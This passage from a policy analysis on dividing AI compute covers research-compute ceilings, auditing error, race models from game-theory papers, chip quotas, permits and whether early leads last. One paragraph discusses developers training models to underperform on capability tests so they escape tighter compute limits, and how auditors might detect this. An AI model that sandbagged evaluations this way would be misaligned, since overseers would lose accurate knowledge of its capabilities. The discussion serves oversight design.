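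Publication might have a larger effect than this because it increases spillovers between companies. It removes much of a company's reason to disguise capability research as other work, but it also spreads any useful results. Companies could ask auditors to let them withhold sensitive code, though under the Project they would still have to publish any progress on capability.

Serving customers can also help train the next model. A company might hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, count the compute as serving customers, and buy the data back. Or it could train on the logs of ordinary customers. The August proposal would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on what customers do. Larsen and Dean instead count any compute for serving customers that feeds into training as capability work, which is why it has its own row in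 their example. Their approach is less disruptive, but it requires auditors to trace where the data goes. If ten percentage points of the 51% used for other customers secretly fed into training, the capability share would be 30% instead of 20%.

A ceiling also gives companies a strong reason to get more research out of each chip. If a company doubled the efficiency of its experiments beyond what it would have achieved anyway, a 15% share would support as much research as a 30% share otherwise would, and the maximum delay would fall from about 13 months to seven. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people could keep making models cheaper to run even during a complete pause. Companies could also generate a large stock of training data before the pause began.

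In reply, the Project proposes measuring the models' capabilities and adjusting the shares if the models improve too quickly. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see what it can do, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to do badly. Adjusting the shares would make the rule more effective but less predictable, since companies would no longer know in advance how much compute they could use for research.

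All of this depends on classifying the work correctly. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own work and most projects are probably a mixture. Publication was meant to avoid this problem. The November proposal addresses it more directly by counting anything that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but it could discourage some of the most useful safety work, since a company would have to fit that work within the same 15% limit as its next model.

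Dean and Larsen don't think their basic auditing method could withstand companies determined to cheat. With extra measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company with a 15% ceiling on research compute could be using 21%. That is 40% more research compute than allowed, and it would lower the limit on the delay to ten months.

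Gan's results suggest that auditors should try to settle whether safety work raises capability before they measure how productive it is. In one test, a regulator had to fix shares of compute before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions about safety research was true. In the worst case, its choice left the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would have. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advanced capability eliminated that loss, but knowing whether safety research was weak didn't reduce it.

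One advantage of limiting compute shares over assessing risk directly is that the same limit applies to every frontier company, and anyone can compare a reported 25% with a limit of 15%. The AI Futures Project considers a good system of risk assessments better in principle, but worries that officials could use them to punish a company they disliked.

### Most of the extra time comes early

The AI Futures Project raises another problem with its own proposal. A constant share gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is worth least. The next table shows where the 9.3 months gained by a 15% ceiling would fall on Gan's capability scale. (Illustrative arithmetic; the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

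| Part of the capability scale | Months with a 66% share | Months with a 15% share | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 18.2 | 7.2 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Whole scale | 18.0 | 27.3 | 9.3 |

The developer gains more than seven months while its models cover the first quarter of the scale, but less than a week and a half in the last quarter. By then its compute has grown so much that 15% of it is a very large amount. The Project would prefer more time at the end, when AI systems could do much of the safety research.

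One alternative in the August proposal would let companies use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule restricts companies most when models are improving fastest, so more of the delay comes near the end. Delay at that stage is also dangerous, because the developer is then running its most powerful models. In Gan's scenario, a longer lag of this kind, set to delay development by at most a year, raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research is useless, about three times the increase under minimum shares.

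Gan's argument for early safety research is compatible with a late slowdown, because officials could require a large share of compute for safety at first and tighten the ceiling on capability research later. The two views conflict more over when to stop capability research altogether. Gan finds that a 12-month pause does the most good at the beginning if safety research stays equally productive throughout. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin the pause is after nine months. Even then, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once.

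### Waiting for a threshold

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, proposes that officials first specify which kinds of automated research would be likely to cause severe harm and at what point. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff to other work only if the company passed that point, and the report recommends no restrictions yet. The other work could be serving customers and developing new applications, or making models safer and helping society cope with them.

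The case for waiting rests partly on uncertainty about whether AI progress will accelerate. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend in capability, but Epoch AI had found no such acceleration by August 2026. Even full automation of AI research might only maintain the current pace of progress. A ceiling imposed now could needlessly delay new medicines and economic growth. Applying the ceiling only after a threshold is crossed might also make agreement easier, because people who think runaway progress is impossible would expect it never to apply.

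The timing of the ceiling favours this approach too. Suppose a 15% ceiling begins only when the developer is halfway up the capability scale, in month 15. The second half then takes 5.6 months, compared with 3.7 if the ceiling applies from the outset and 2.9 with no ceiling. Yet the last milestone arrives less than three months late. The late ceiling gains more time with the strongest models because the developer hasn't spent the previous two years accumulating chips under a restriction. (This is illustrative arithmetic on the same assumptions as the table.)

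But at full speed, the halfway point comes less than three months before the end. Officials would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and impose the ceiling within a few weeks. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or that models might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone accepted that they had reached the first. With an early ceiling, much of the delay happens while models are still weak, but the timing doesn't have to be as precise.

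The Institute for Progress wants preparations to start now so that officials can act quickly. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre where inspectors could verify everything the chips were doing. It also wants companies to publish more about their progress in automating research. But in the accompanying article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise against making these disclosures compulsory. They want legal requirements to focus instead on how companies manage risks and report incidents. Officials might then have to rely on voluntary figures to judge whether a company was near the threshold, and the companies closest to it would have the most to lose by publishing them.

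## Effects on investment and on the incentive to race

In the calculations so far, compute grows at a set pace regardless of the allocation rule. In practice, its growth depends on how many chips developers can afford and how many manufacturers expect to sell, and an allocation rule can change both. The rule can also change how hard developers race, because a developer with a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners than one with a long lead.

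### From entitlements to revenue to more chips

A developer earns money with its chips and spends some of it on more chips. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, a developer with a million chips earns $20 billion a year after running costs, and every developer spends half its earnings on new chips. If four developers have a million chips each, together they earn $80 billion and add a million chips in a year.

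If one developer instead has 3.4 million chips and the others have 200,000 each, the number they add depends on how earnings rise with size. (The figures are invented.)

| How a developer's earnings rise with its chips | Chips added, equal division | Chips added, lopsided division |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root | 1.00 million | 0.80 million |
| In proportion | 1.00 million | 1.00 million |
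| Faster than in proportion (power of 1.2) | 1.00 million | 1.19 million |

The square root describes a developer that serves its most valuable customers first and earns less from each additional one. The favoured developer could then earn more by renting chips to its rivals, so trade would remove most of the difference. The last row describes a market in which the best model attracts most customers. A developer with hardly any competitors might also charge high prices and serve fewer people, so it would make more profit per chip but want fewer chips.

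However, earnings pay for only part of the growth. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At the invented prices, tripling a stock of four million chips would cost $320 billion, four times what the equal developers earn. Investors have to supply the rest, and they care more about future earnings than present ones. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget in early 2026 on uses other than serving paying customers, so it was clearly expanding ahead of its revenue.

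The initial allocation affects investment mainly through what it implies about how many chips a developer can use in later years. A developer with 200,000 chips and the right to buy more can raise money for a large data centre. If the rule instead fixes its share for ten years and bans trade, investors have no reason to pay for chips it is not allowed to use.

### Where the refused chips go

Whether a quota moves chips to other buyers or reduces production depends on how manufacturers respond when the refused orders lower the price. For a small quota, the fraction of refused chips that other buyers take is roughly

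w × d / (e + w × d)

Here w is the unrestricted buyers' share of the market. When the price falls by 1%, these buyers increase their orders by d% and manufacturers cut production by e%. Suppose manufacturers make ten million chips a year, a quota blocks orders for one million, and d is 1.

| Cut in production when the price falls by 1% | Refused chips sold to others | Fall in world production |
|---|---|---|
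| None | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 470,000 | 530,000 |
| 3% | 230,000 | 770,000 |

(Illustrative arithmetic on the stated assumptions.)

The first row is probably closest to what would happen within a year. AI chips already take nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so spare capacity is scarce and other buyers would take the chips in the next few shipments. The lower rows become more realistic later, when manufacturers decide whether to build another factory. A quota can therefore redirect chips at first and reduce production afterwards. If American frontier developers buy the refused chips, the quota speeds up frontier development in the meantime.

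A cap on the world total would have a stronger effect on factories, since no other buyer could take the surplus. Manufacturers would not build capacity they could not use. If governments lifted the cap after three years, compute could not return to its old path until new factories were ready. A temporary cap might therefore delay progress for longer than it lasted.

Buyers also look for chips the rule doesn't cover, such as the Nvidia graphics cards Chinese companies bought in 2026. This is also leakage, but the chips stay in the restricted country.

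### When exclusion creates a new supplier

A restricted country can also make its own chips. Its manufacturers gain customers who can no longer buy better chips abroad, and learn from each batch they make. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC raised the yield on its production line for Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. Yield is the share of chips that work, so each silicon wafer would have produced twice as many usable chips.

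SMIC kept some foreign help despite the controls on manufacturing equipment. In October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines, but Japanese and Dutch toolmakers had to withdraw only those with American passports. In early 2025, the Japanese and Dutch governments were still refusing to ban the servicing of machines already in China. Their companies argued that, under a ban, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would take over the servicing and China would become independent sooner. Rhodium Group thinks the continued servicing seriously weakens the American strategy, because delaying China is less useful if SMIC uses the time to improve.

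A country under a chip quota can build a large chip industry and still fall further behind in compute. Suppose a quota denies a country a million chips a year, and its own factories initially replace 4% of them. If the factories double production every year, they can replace all of the missing chips in under five years. But if the country would have tripled its imports every year without the quota, its factories would replace a smaller share of the missing chips each year. The forecast fall in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's fits this pattern.

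A partial quota gives domestic manufacturers less help than a ban. Each H200 that a Chinese developer buys from Nvidia is a sale Huawei might otherwise have made. However, the Chinese government can subsidise Huawei or tell companies to buy from it, so allowing some imports wouldn't necessarily stop China's chip industry from growing. According to Rhodium Group, the US government now seems willing to accept Chinese self-reliance as a consequence of its policy and aims to confine Chinese suppliers to their home market.

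The Diffusion rule was partly meant to tie other countries to American suppliers before China could offer an alternative. But its ceilings could have left those countries with orders that American companies weren't allowed to fill. Huawei could have filled them only if SMIC could make enough chips for both Chinese and foreign customers. A quota that reduces one manufacturer's output may therefore increase the world's total capacity in the long run.

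### How permits change the incentive to expand

If a rule caps compute through permits, how governments issue them affects which developers expand. A fixed free allowance and an auction create the same incentive at the margin, because using a permit costs a developer the permit's market price in both cases.

An allowance tied to output is different because a company that expands receives more permits. The earlier one-company model from *AI Cap-and-Trade* shows how much this can matter. With a compute cost of 0.01 per unit and a permit price of 0.01, the company uses 7.1 units under either an auction or a fixed free allowance. If each extra unit earns it 90% of a permit, the effective price of permits falls to 0.001 and it uses 9.5. Without any permit cost it would use 10, so the scheme hardly restrains it. (These are illustrative calculations.)

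If the total is fixed, every company wants to expand but can do so only by buying permits from another. The permit price has to rise tenfold, to 0.10, before each company wants only 7.1 units again. Total compute is then the same as under an auction, but a newcomer without an output record pays ten times as much for permits.

The methods also leave different amounts of money with developers. Suppose a permit for one chip costs $5,000 a year. A developer with free permits for a million chips keeps $5 billion a year that it would have paid at an auction. It can use the money to hire researchers or outbid a newcomer for permits, though not to raise the world's total compute. An auction gives the money to the government and makes competition between the two developers more equal.

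Free permits can cause a rush to buy chips before a scheme begins. Suppose governments announce that each company will receive a permit for each chip it owns next January, and that each permit will be worth $5,000 a year for five years. Owning another chip by that date would then earn the company $25,000. If a chip's price is $40,000, the permit would cover more than 60% of it. The scheme would accelerate the growth it was meant to limit. Governments could avoid this by using a date in the past or by auctioning the permits.

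### How a close rival reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of how a race can make developers less careful. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so more caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

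A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e measures how much the team dislikes a rival's success. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth almost s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader can be as careful as it likes up to the point where the two are equal:

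s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead is 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team is ahead of the next by a third on average when there are two teams, and by a fifth when there are four. At the same enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 61%. (These figures apply the model's formulas to chosen values.)

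In this model, dividing compute equally is dangerous if it brings the leading developers closer in capability. It wouldn't make them equally capable, though, because their researchers and methods would still differ. Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which extra teams reduce the danger. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

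The teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond when a rival becomes more careful. Under this assumption, information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. In the example with four teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 61% to 50% if no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

### When dearer compute makes developers safer

The Armstrong model leaves out the cost of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. A disaster hurts all of them. Performance p and the odds of avoiding disaster s follow

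p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α / p^θ

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponent θ is the safety tax, or how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all one half, the odds improve by 19%. If θ is instead 1.5, they worsen by 16%, because the developer gains capability faster than it learns to control it. Accordingly, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A permit price could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how hard it is to make capable systems safe.

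They also consider a compute subsidy for one developer. A very large subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can spend most of its compute on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely unless the safety tax is low. A moderately unequal division of compute could therefore be more dangerous than an equal one, even if a very unequal one were safer. The result also requires a fixed prize for winning. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might keep racing even without a close rival.

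When one developer is better at turning compute into performance, a strong safety tax favours subsidising that developer, because a wider gap reduces the competitive pressure on it. When the safety tax is weak, subsidising the less productive developer can be safer, because it no longer has to neglect safety to keep up. At the highest safety tax values tested, giving no subsidy was best.

Subsidising the developer most worried about disaster doesn't always help. Its less worried rival may respond to the new competition by neglecting safety, and the subsidised developer's extra caution may not make up for that.

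Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, not by proving them. Their subsidies also change the price of each extra unit, whereas a fixed, tradable entitlement does not. In this model, a larger entitlement would make a developer richer without changing its balance between performance and safety, as long as it could sell any unused part at the market price. Allowances tied to output would act more like a subsidy.

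### What a month's lead is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* keeps the capability scale and growing compute from Gan's equation but has developers compete for a commercial prize. Each developer chooses a fixed research share. Reaching the end of the scale a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A disaster at any developer destroys every developer's business.

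A developer in this model slows down by another month only if the month reduces the accumulated danger enough to be worth it. For three developers under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, to compensate for receiving profits later. For a developer that chooses alone it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 8.3% a month

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from each developer counting only a third of the danger it creates, and about 7.5 comes from the prize.

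When the three developers race, they use 50% of their compute for research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would use 0.06% for research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Restraint could therefore delay the frontier by more than four years, far more than most divisions of compute considered so far. A cut in research compute of this size could delay it by at most about 58 months.

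These figures depend on the scenario. The paper sets κ to make racing developers choose a 50% research share, so the model doesn't predict that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of the AI Futures Project's 75%, a common rule reduces that chance by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

In the basic version, two developers would use 11% of their compute for research, three would use 50%, and four would use the maximum of 95%. But each new developer brings its own chips, so these figures don't show the effect of dividing a fixed stock. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which increases both total speed and the risk if AGI arrives. It also finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner,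 but that the effect on this risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Above that number, according to the paper, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

The contest formula can also compare the two divisions of four million chips. With equal shares and equal effort, each of the four developers has a 25% chance of the prize. Under the lopsided division, the favoured developer would finish about 16 months before the others, which gives it a 53% chance and each rival 16%. Finishing a month earlier would be worth about 2.4% to each of the equal developers, 2.2% to the favoured one and 2.0% to each small one. (This is illustrative arithmetic with the paper's values and a prize three times as large as the rest of each developer's business. It leaves out any difference in danger.)

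The lopsided division therefore weakens the incentive to race by only about a tenth to a sixth, because even a 16-month lead doesn't decide this contest. A regulator could have a larger effect by changing the value of a lead. Halving κ reduces the research share of three racing developers from 50% to 8%, while doubling it raises the share to 95%. A rule that gave next year's chips to whoever made the most progress would act like an increase in κ, even if everyone started with equal shares. If all developers published their findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in this model they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

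Racing can also offset part of the benefit of requiring a minimum share of compute for safety. If every developer must use 25% of its compute for safety, the racing developers raise their research share to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

### When rivals hold each other back

Equal rivals look less dangerous when each can see and respond to the other's actions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm's system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

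Profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety:

| Effective rate of disaster when racing | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint from a tie |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not racing in every situation |

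With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer to move at the speed of safety research. But a firm whose rival always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. It slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up.

In this model, the leader shows restraint by pausing or slowing while the follower catches up, and then the two advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races on instead. The leader would also lose more by waiting if the follower were slow to catch up. The model gives both firms the same top speed, but an unequal division of compute would make their top speeds differ. With a research elasticity of one half, a developer with 200,000 chips works about a quarter as fast as one with 3.4 million, so the leader would have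 to wait about four times as long for it to close a given gap as it would for a follower with equal compute.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm sees its rival's new capability only when the rival releases it. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms hold back only if the lag between development and release is short enough, because a longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. If the danger is high enough, they hold back however long the lag is. The effect of secrecy here is nearly the reverse of Armstrong's result on information, because a firm can use what it learns to punish a rival that speeds up.

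### Which assumption decides

Equal shares of compute strengthen the incentive to race if developers must commit before they can see what their rivals do. They make restraint easier if developers can see a rival speed up and respond while it still matters. Suppose two equal developers agree to go slowly for 18 months, but one cheats from the start. It gains 2 units a month until its rival notices, then loses 1 unit a month for the rest of the period because both are racing. The cheater comes out ahead only if its rival takes more than six months to notice.

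If one developer has most of the chips, it gains less by cheating, but its small rival can also impose a smaller penalty. With invented figures of 1 a month for the gain and 0.2 a month for the penalty, cheating becomes worthwhile after only three months in secret. If the gain fell by the same proportion as the penalty, the limit would stay at six months. If neither developer could respond to the other's cheating, both would cheat under either division.

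Weak evidence suggests that people respond to one another's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices, as mutual restraint requires. Participants who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development. A very unequal division of compute might therefore make the leader more cautious and the followers more reckless. The followers' recklessness matters less if only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, than if every developer can.

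*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. In its model, two states choose once between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are almost level and fear losing more than they fear disaster, both race. If the cost of losing control of AI is high enough, both pause. In some cases between these, each would pause if it trusted the other. In others, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The preprint argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Aguirre, a co-author, has proposed limits on training.

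*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and AI companies. Players found it hard to establish trust. They tried to accumulate compute, often deceived one another about agreements to slow down, and sometimes used military force to stop the winner from using its AI. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made conflict more likely. These findings are the organisers' impressions of a game they designed, so they are better evidence of what players might do than of how often governments would do it.

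The order in which governments act could therefore matter as much as the shares they choose. If they equalise compute before anyone can verify how developers use it, they narrow the gap between rivals without giving them a reason to trust each other. Publishing accounts every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, would give a developer that cheats much less time than the six months in the example, provided that auditors could detect the hidden work. Equal shares would then be more likely to slow frontier development than to speed it up.

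## Whether an early advantage lasts

An allocation rule can put one developer ahead of its rivals for a few years. The rule's effect decades later depends on whether the lead then shrinks, stays the same or grows.

### When a 10 percent lead fades and when it explodes

Suppose a developer's technology, A, improves at this speed:

speed of A = c × A^β

A developer with more compute has a higher c. The exponent β measures feedback, the extent to which better technology speeds up further research. If β is below 1, percentage growth slows as technology improves, because good ideas get harder to find faster than better tools can compensate. If β is 1, technology grows by a constant percentage. If β is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising.

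Take two developers with the same compute, so that c is 1 for both. One starts with A at 1.1 and the other at 1. For any β other than 1, the solution is

A^(1−β) = A₀^(1−β) + (1 − β) × c × t

where A₀ is the starting level and t is time. The table shows how far ahead the leader is at different times. (The table and the other calculations in this part are illustrative arithmetic, and they leave out copying, which would narrow every lead.)

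| β | Lead at the start | At time 0.5 | At time 0.9 | At time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 1,000% | Formula has broken down |

With β at 2, the leader reaches 110 by time 0.9 and its rival only 10, so the leader's technology is eleven times as good. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite values. No real technology could reach infinity, so something would have to weaken the feedback first.

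In every row, a follower with the same compute as the leader reaches each level about 0.1 units of time later. A one-time head start therefore brings all later levels forward by the same amount, whatever β is. But β affects how much that lead matters, because a month's lead is a small advantage if technology improves by 1% a month and a large one if it doubles every week.

A permanent difference in compute is another matter. Suppose both developers start with A at 1, but one has a c that is 10% higher for good. If β is one half, its lead grows towards 21% and never fades. In general, for β below 1, the ratio between the two technologies approaches

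(c₁ / c₂)^(1/(1−β))

The developer with the lower c also takes 10% longer to reach each level. It reaches the leader's year-10 level in year 11 and the leader's year-20 level in year 22. If everyone's compute keeps growing at the same exponential rate, the delay is bounded, as before, but the lead in technology still approaches the same ratio.

Among the four developers, the favoured one has seventeen times as many chips as each rival, so with a research elasticity of one half its c is about 4.1 times as high as theirs. Suppose c is 1 a year for a developer with 200,000 chips, β is one half and everyone's technology starts at 1. If the lopsided division continues, the favoured developer is 13 times as advanced as its rivals by year ten, and the ratio approaches 17. If a regulator instead gives everyone a million chips after one year, the favoured developer is about four times as advanced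 at that point but only 29% ahead by year ten. If β were 1, the same one-year advantage would leave it permanently 23 times as advanced.

### How strong the feedback is now

Whether a short-lived allocation can have a permanent effect thus depends heavily on whether β is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask the same question about AI research as a whole. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

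Research progress affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with research. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect alone is much too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration. For AI progress to accelerate in this way, the help that AI systems give researchers would have to make up the difference.

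Cunningham and colleagues combine several estimates to find how much AI would have to boost research effort for progress to become self-sustaining. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so tripling research effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Those seven points would then have to triple research effort again, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

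The actual figure appears to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would almost double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

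They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. One sign is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that AI labour has become much more valuable, but it also means that research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, each unit of research achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

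A later estimate by Tadepalli puts the feedback closer to the threshold. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and also does those tasks with ever less compute. On a scale where 1 is the threshold for both, the spread of automation scores 3.45 and efficiency only 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

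The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much models help researchers now, while Tadepalli works out where recent trends would eventually lead. Omitting the compute needed for experiments and training also makes an acceleration easier in his model. Both results are compatible with a β slightly below 1, in which case an early lead would fade very slowly. At a β of 0.9, about half of a 10% lead would remain after both developers had improved their technology a thousandfold.

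Even if β rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe several bottlenecks:

- Researchers may still have to do the parts that AI does badly, such as choosing which problems matter.
- Experiments may need more chips than the developer has, however many ideas its models produce.
- Good training data may run out.
- Some improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

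AI's improvements to training could speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total by slightly less than half, and improving it further can save little more. The first developer to make these improvements would pull ahead for a while, but its progress would then be limited by the other stage, as its rivals' would be, and they would catch up.

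*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If a developer takes six months to test a new model and teach its researchers to use it, each round of feedback takes at least that long, however large the improvement. A developer that adopts its own models quickly could therefore gain on a rival with more compute.

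### Early choices that other people build on

An advantage can also last without speeding up research, if others build on an early choice until it becomes hard to change. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance could decide which of two technologies everyone ends up using.

Imagine two chip designs, X and Y. Half of all developers get a value of 10 from X and 8 from Y, and for the other half these values are reversed. Each design becomes more useful as people write software for it, so every earlier user adds 0.1 to the value of X or 0.2 to the value of Y. If the first 21 developers to receive chips all prefer X, they choose X. It is then worth 10.1 even to a developer that would have preferred Y, which is still worth only 10. Everyone afterwards chooses X. Once X has 100 users, it is worth 18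 or 20 to the next developer, whereas Y would have been worth 28 or 30 with the same number. An allocation rule that served those 21 developers first would have locked in the worse design. (The numbers are invented.)

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of an early advantage that lasted in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had bought it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use even though the later Dvorak layout was faster.

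Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), where they found the evidence for Dvorak's superiority weak. Much of it came from a seriously flawed wartime US Navy study in which August Dvorak himself had probably been involved, and a more careful government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a neglected technology is much better, somebody can make money by correcting the mistake. In the example, the maker of Y could offer the next 21 buyers discounts totaling at most 44, and every later buyer would then choose Y without a discount.

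Their objection is persuasive for chips. A manufacturer with a better design has a strong reason to subsidise early customers, and chips go out of date so quickly that buyers soon have to choose again. Software lasts longer. Programmers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to other chips is expensive. But Anthropic's plan to use up to a million of Google's TPUs shows that a large developer can afford to move. A rule that left most developers too small to do so could prolong Nvidia's position.

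The objection is weaker for research methods, because a neglected idea may have no owner who would profit from promoting it, and nobody may know how good it is. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had worked out how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the method became dominant only after 2012, when they could use graphics chips developed for video games. A lack of suitable hardware can therefore delay a good idea for decades without shutting it out permanently, though nobody knows how many better ideas are still neglected.

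Current methods may have won a similar lottery because researchers expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the resulting dependence on scale with an extreme formula, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability can never exceed 100, even if A rises from 10 to 1,000. An early allocation could therefore influence which methods researchers develop, and those methods could remain in use long after the chips had gone, much as the Georgia surveyors' plots determined the size of farms for generations.

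Dividing compute among several developers gives some protection against this, but only if they don't all use the same methods. Developers that buy the same chips and hire from the same universities may all make the same mistake.

### How growing compute wears away an agreement

Growth in compute dilutes an initial allocation, and it can also destroy an agreement between rivals even if both keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this could happen during a pause in frontier development.

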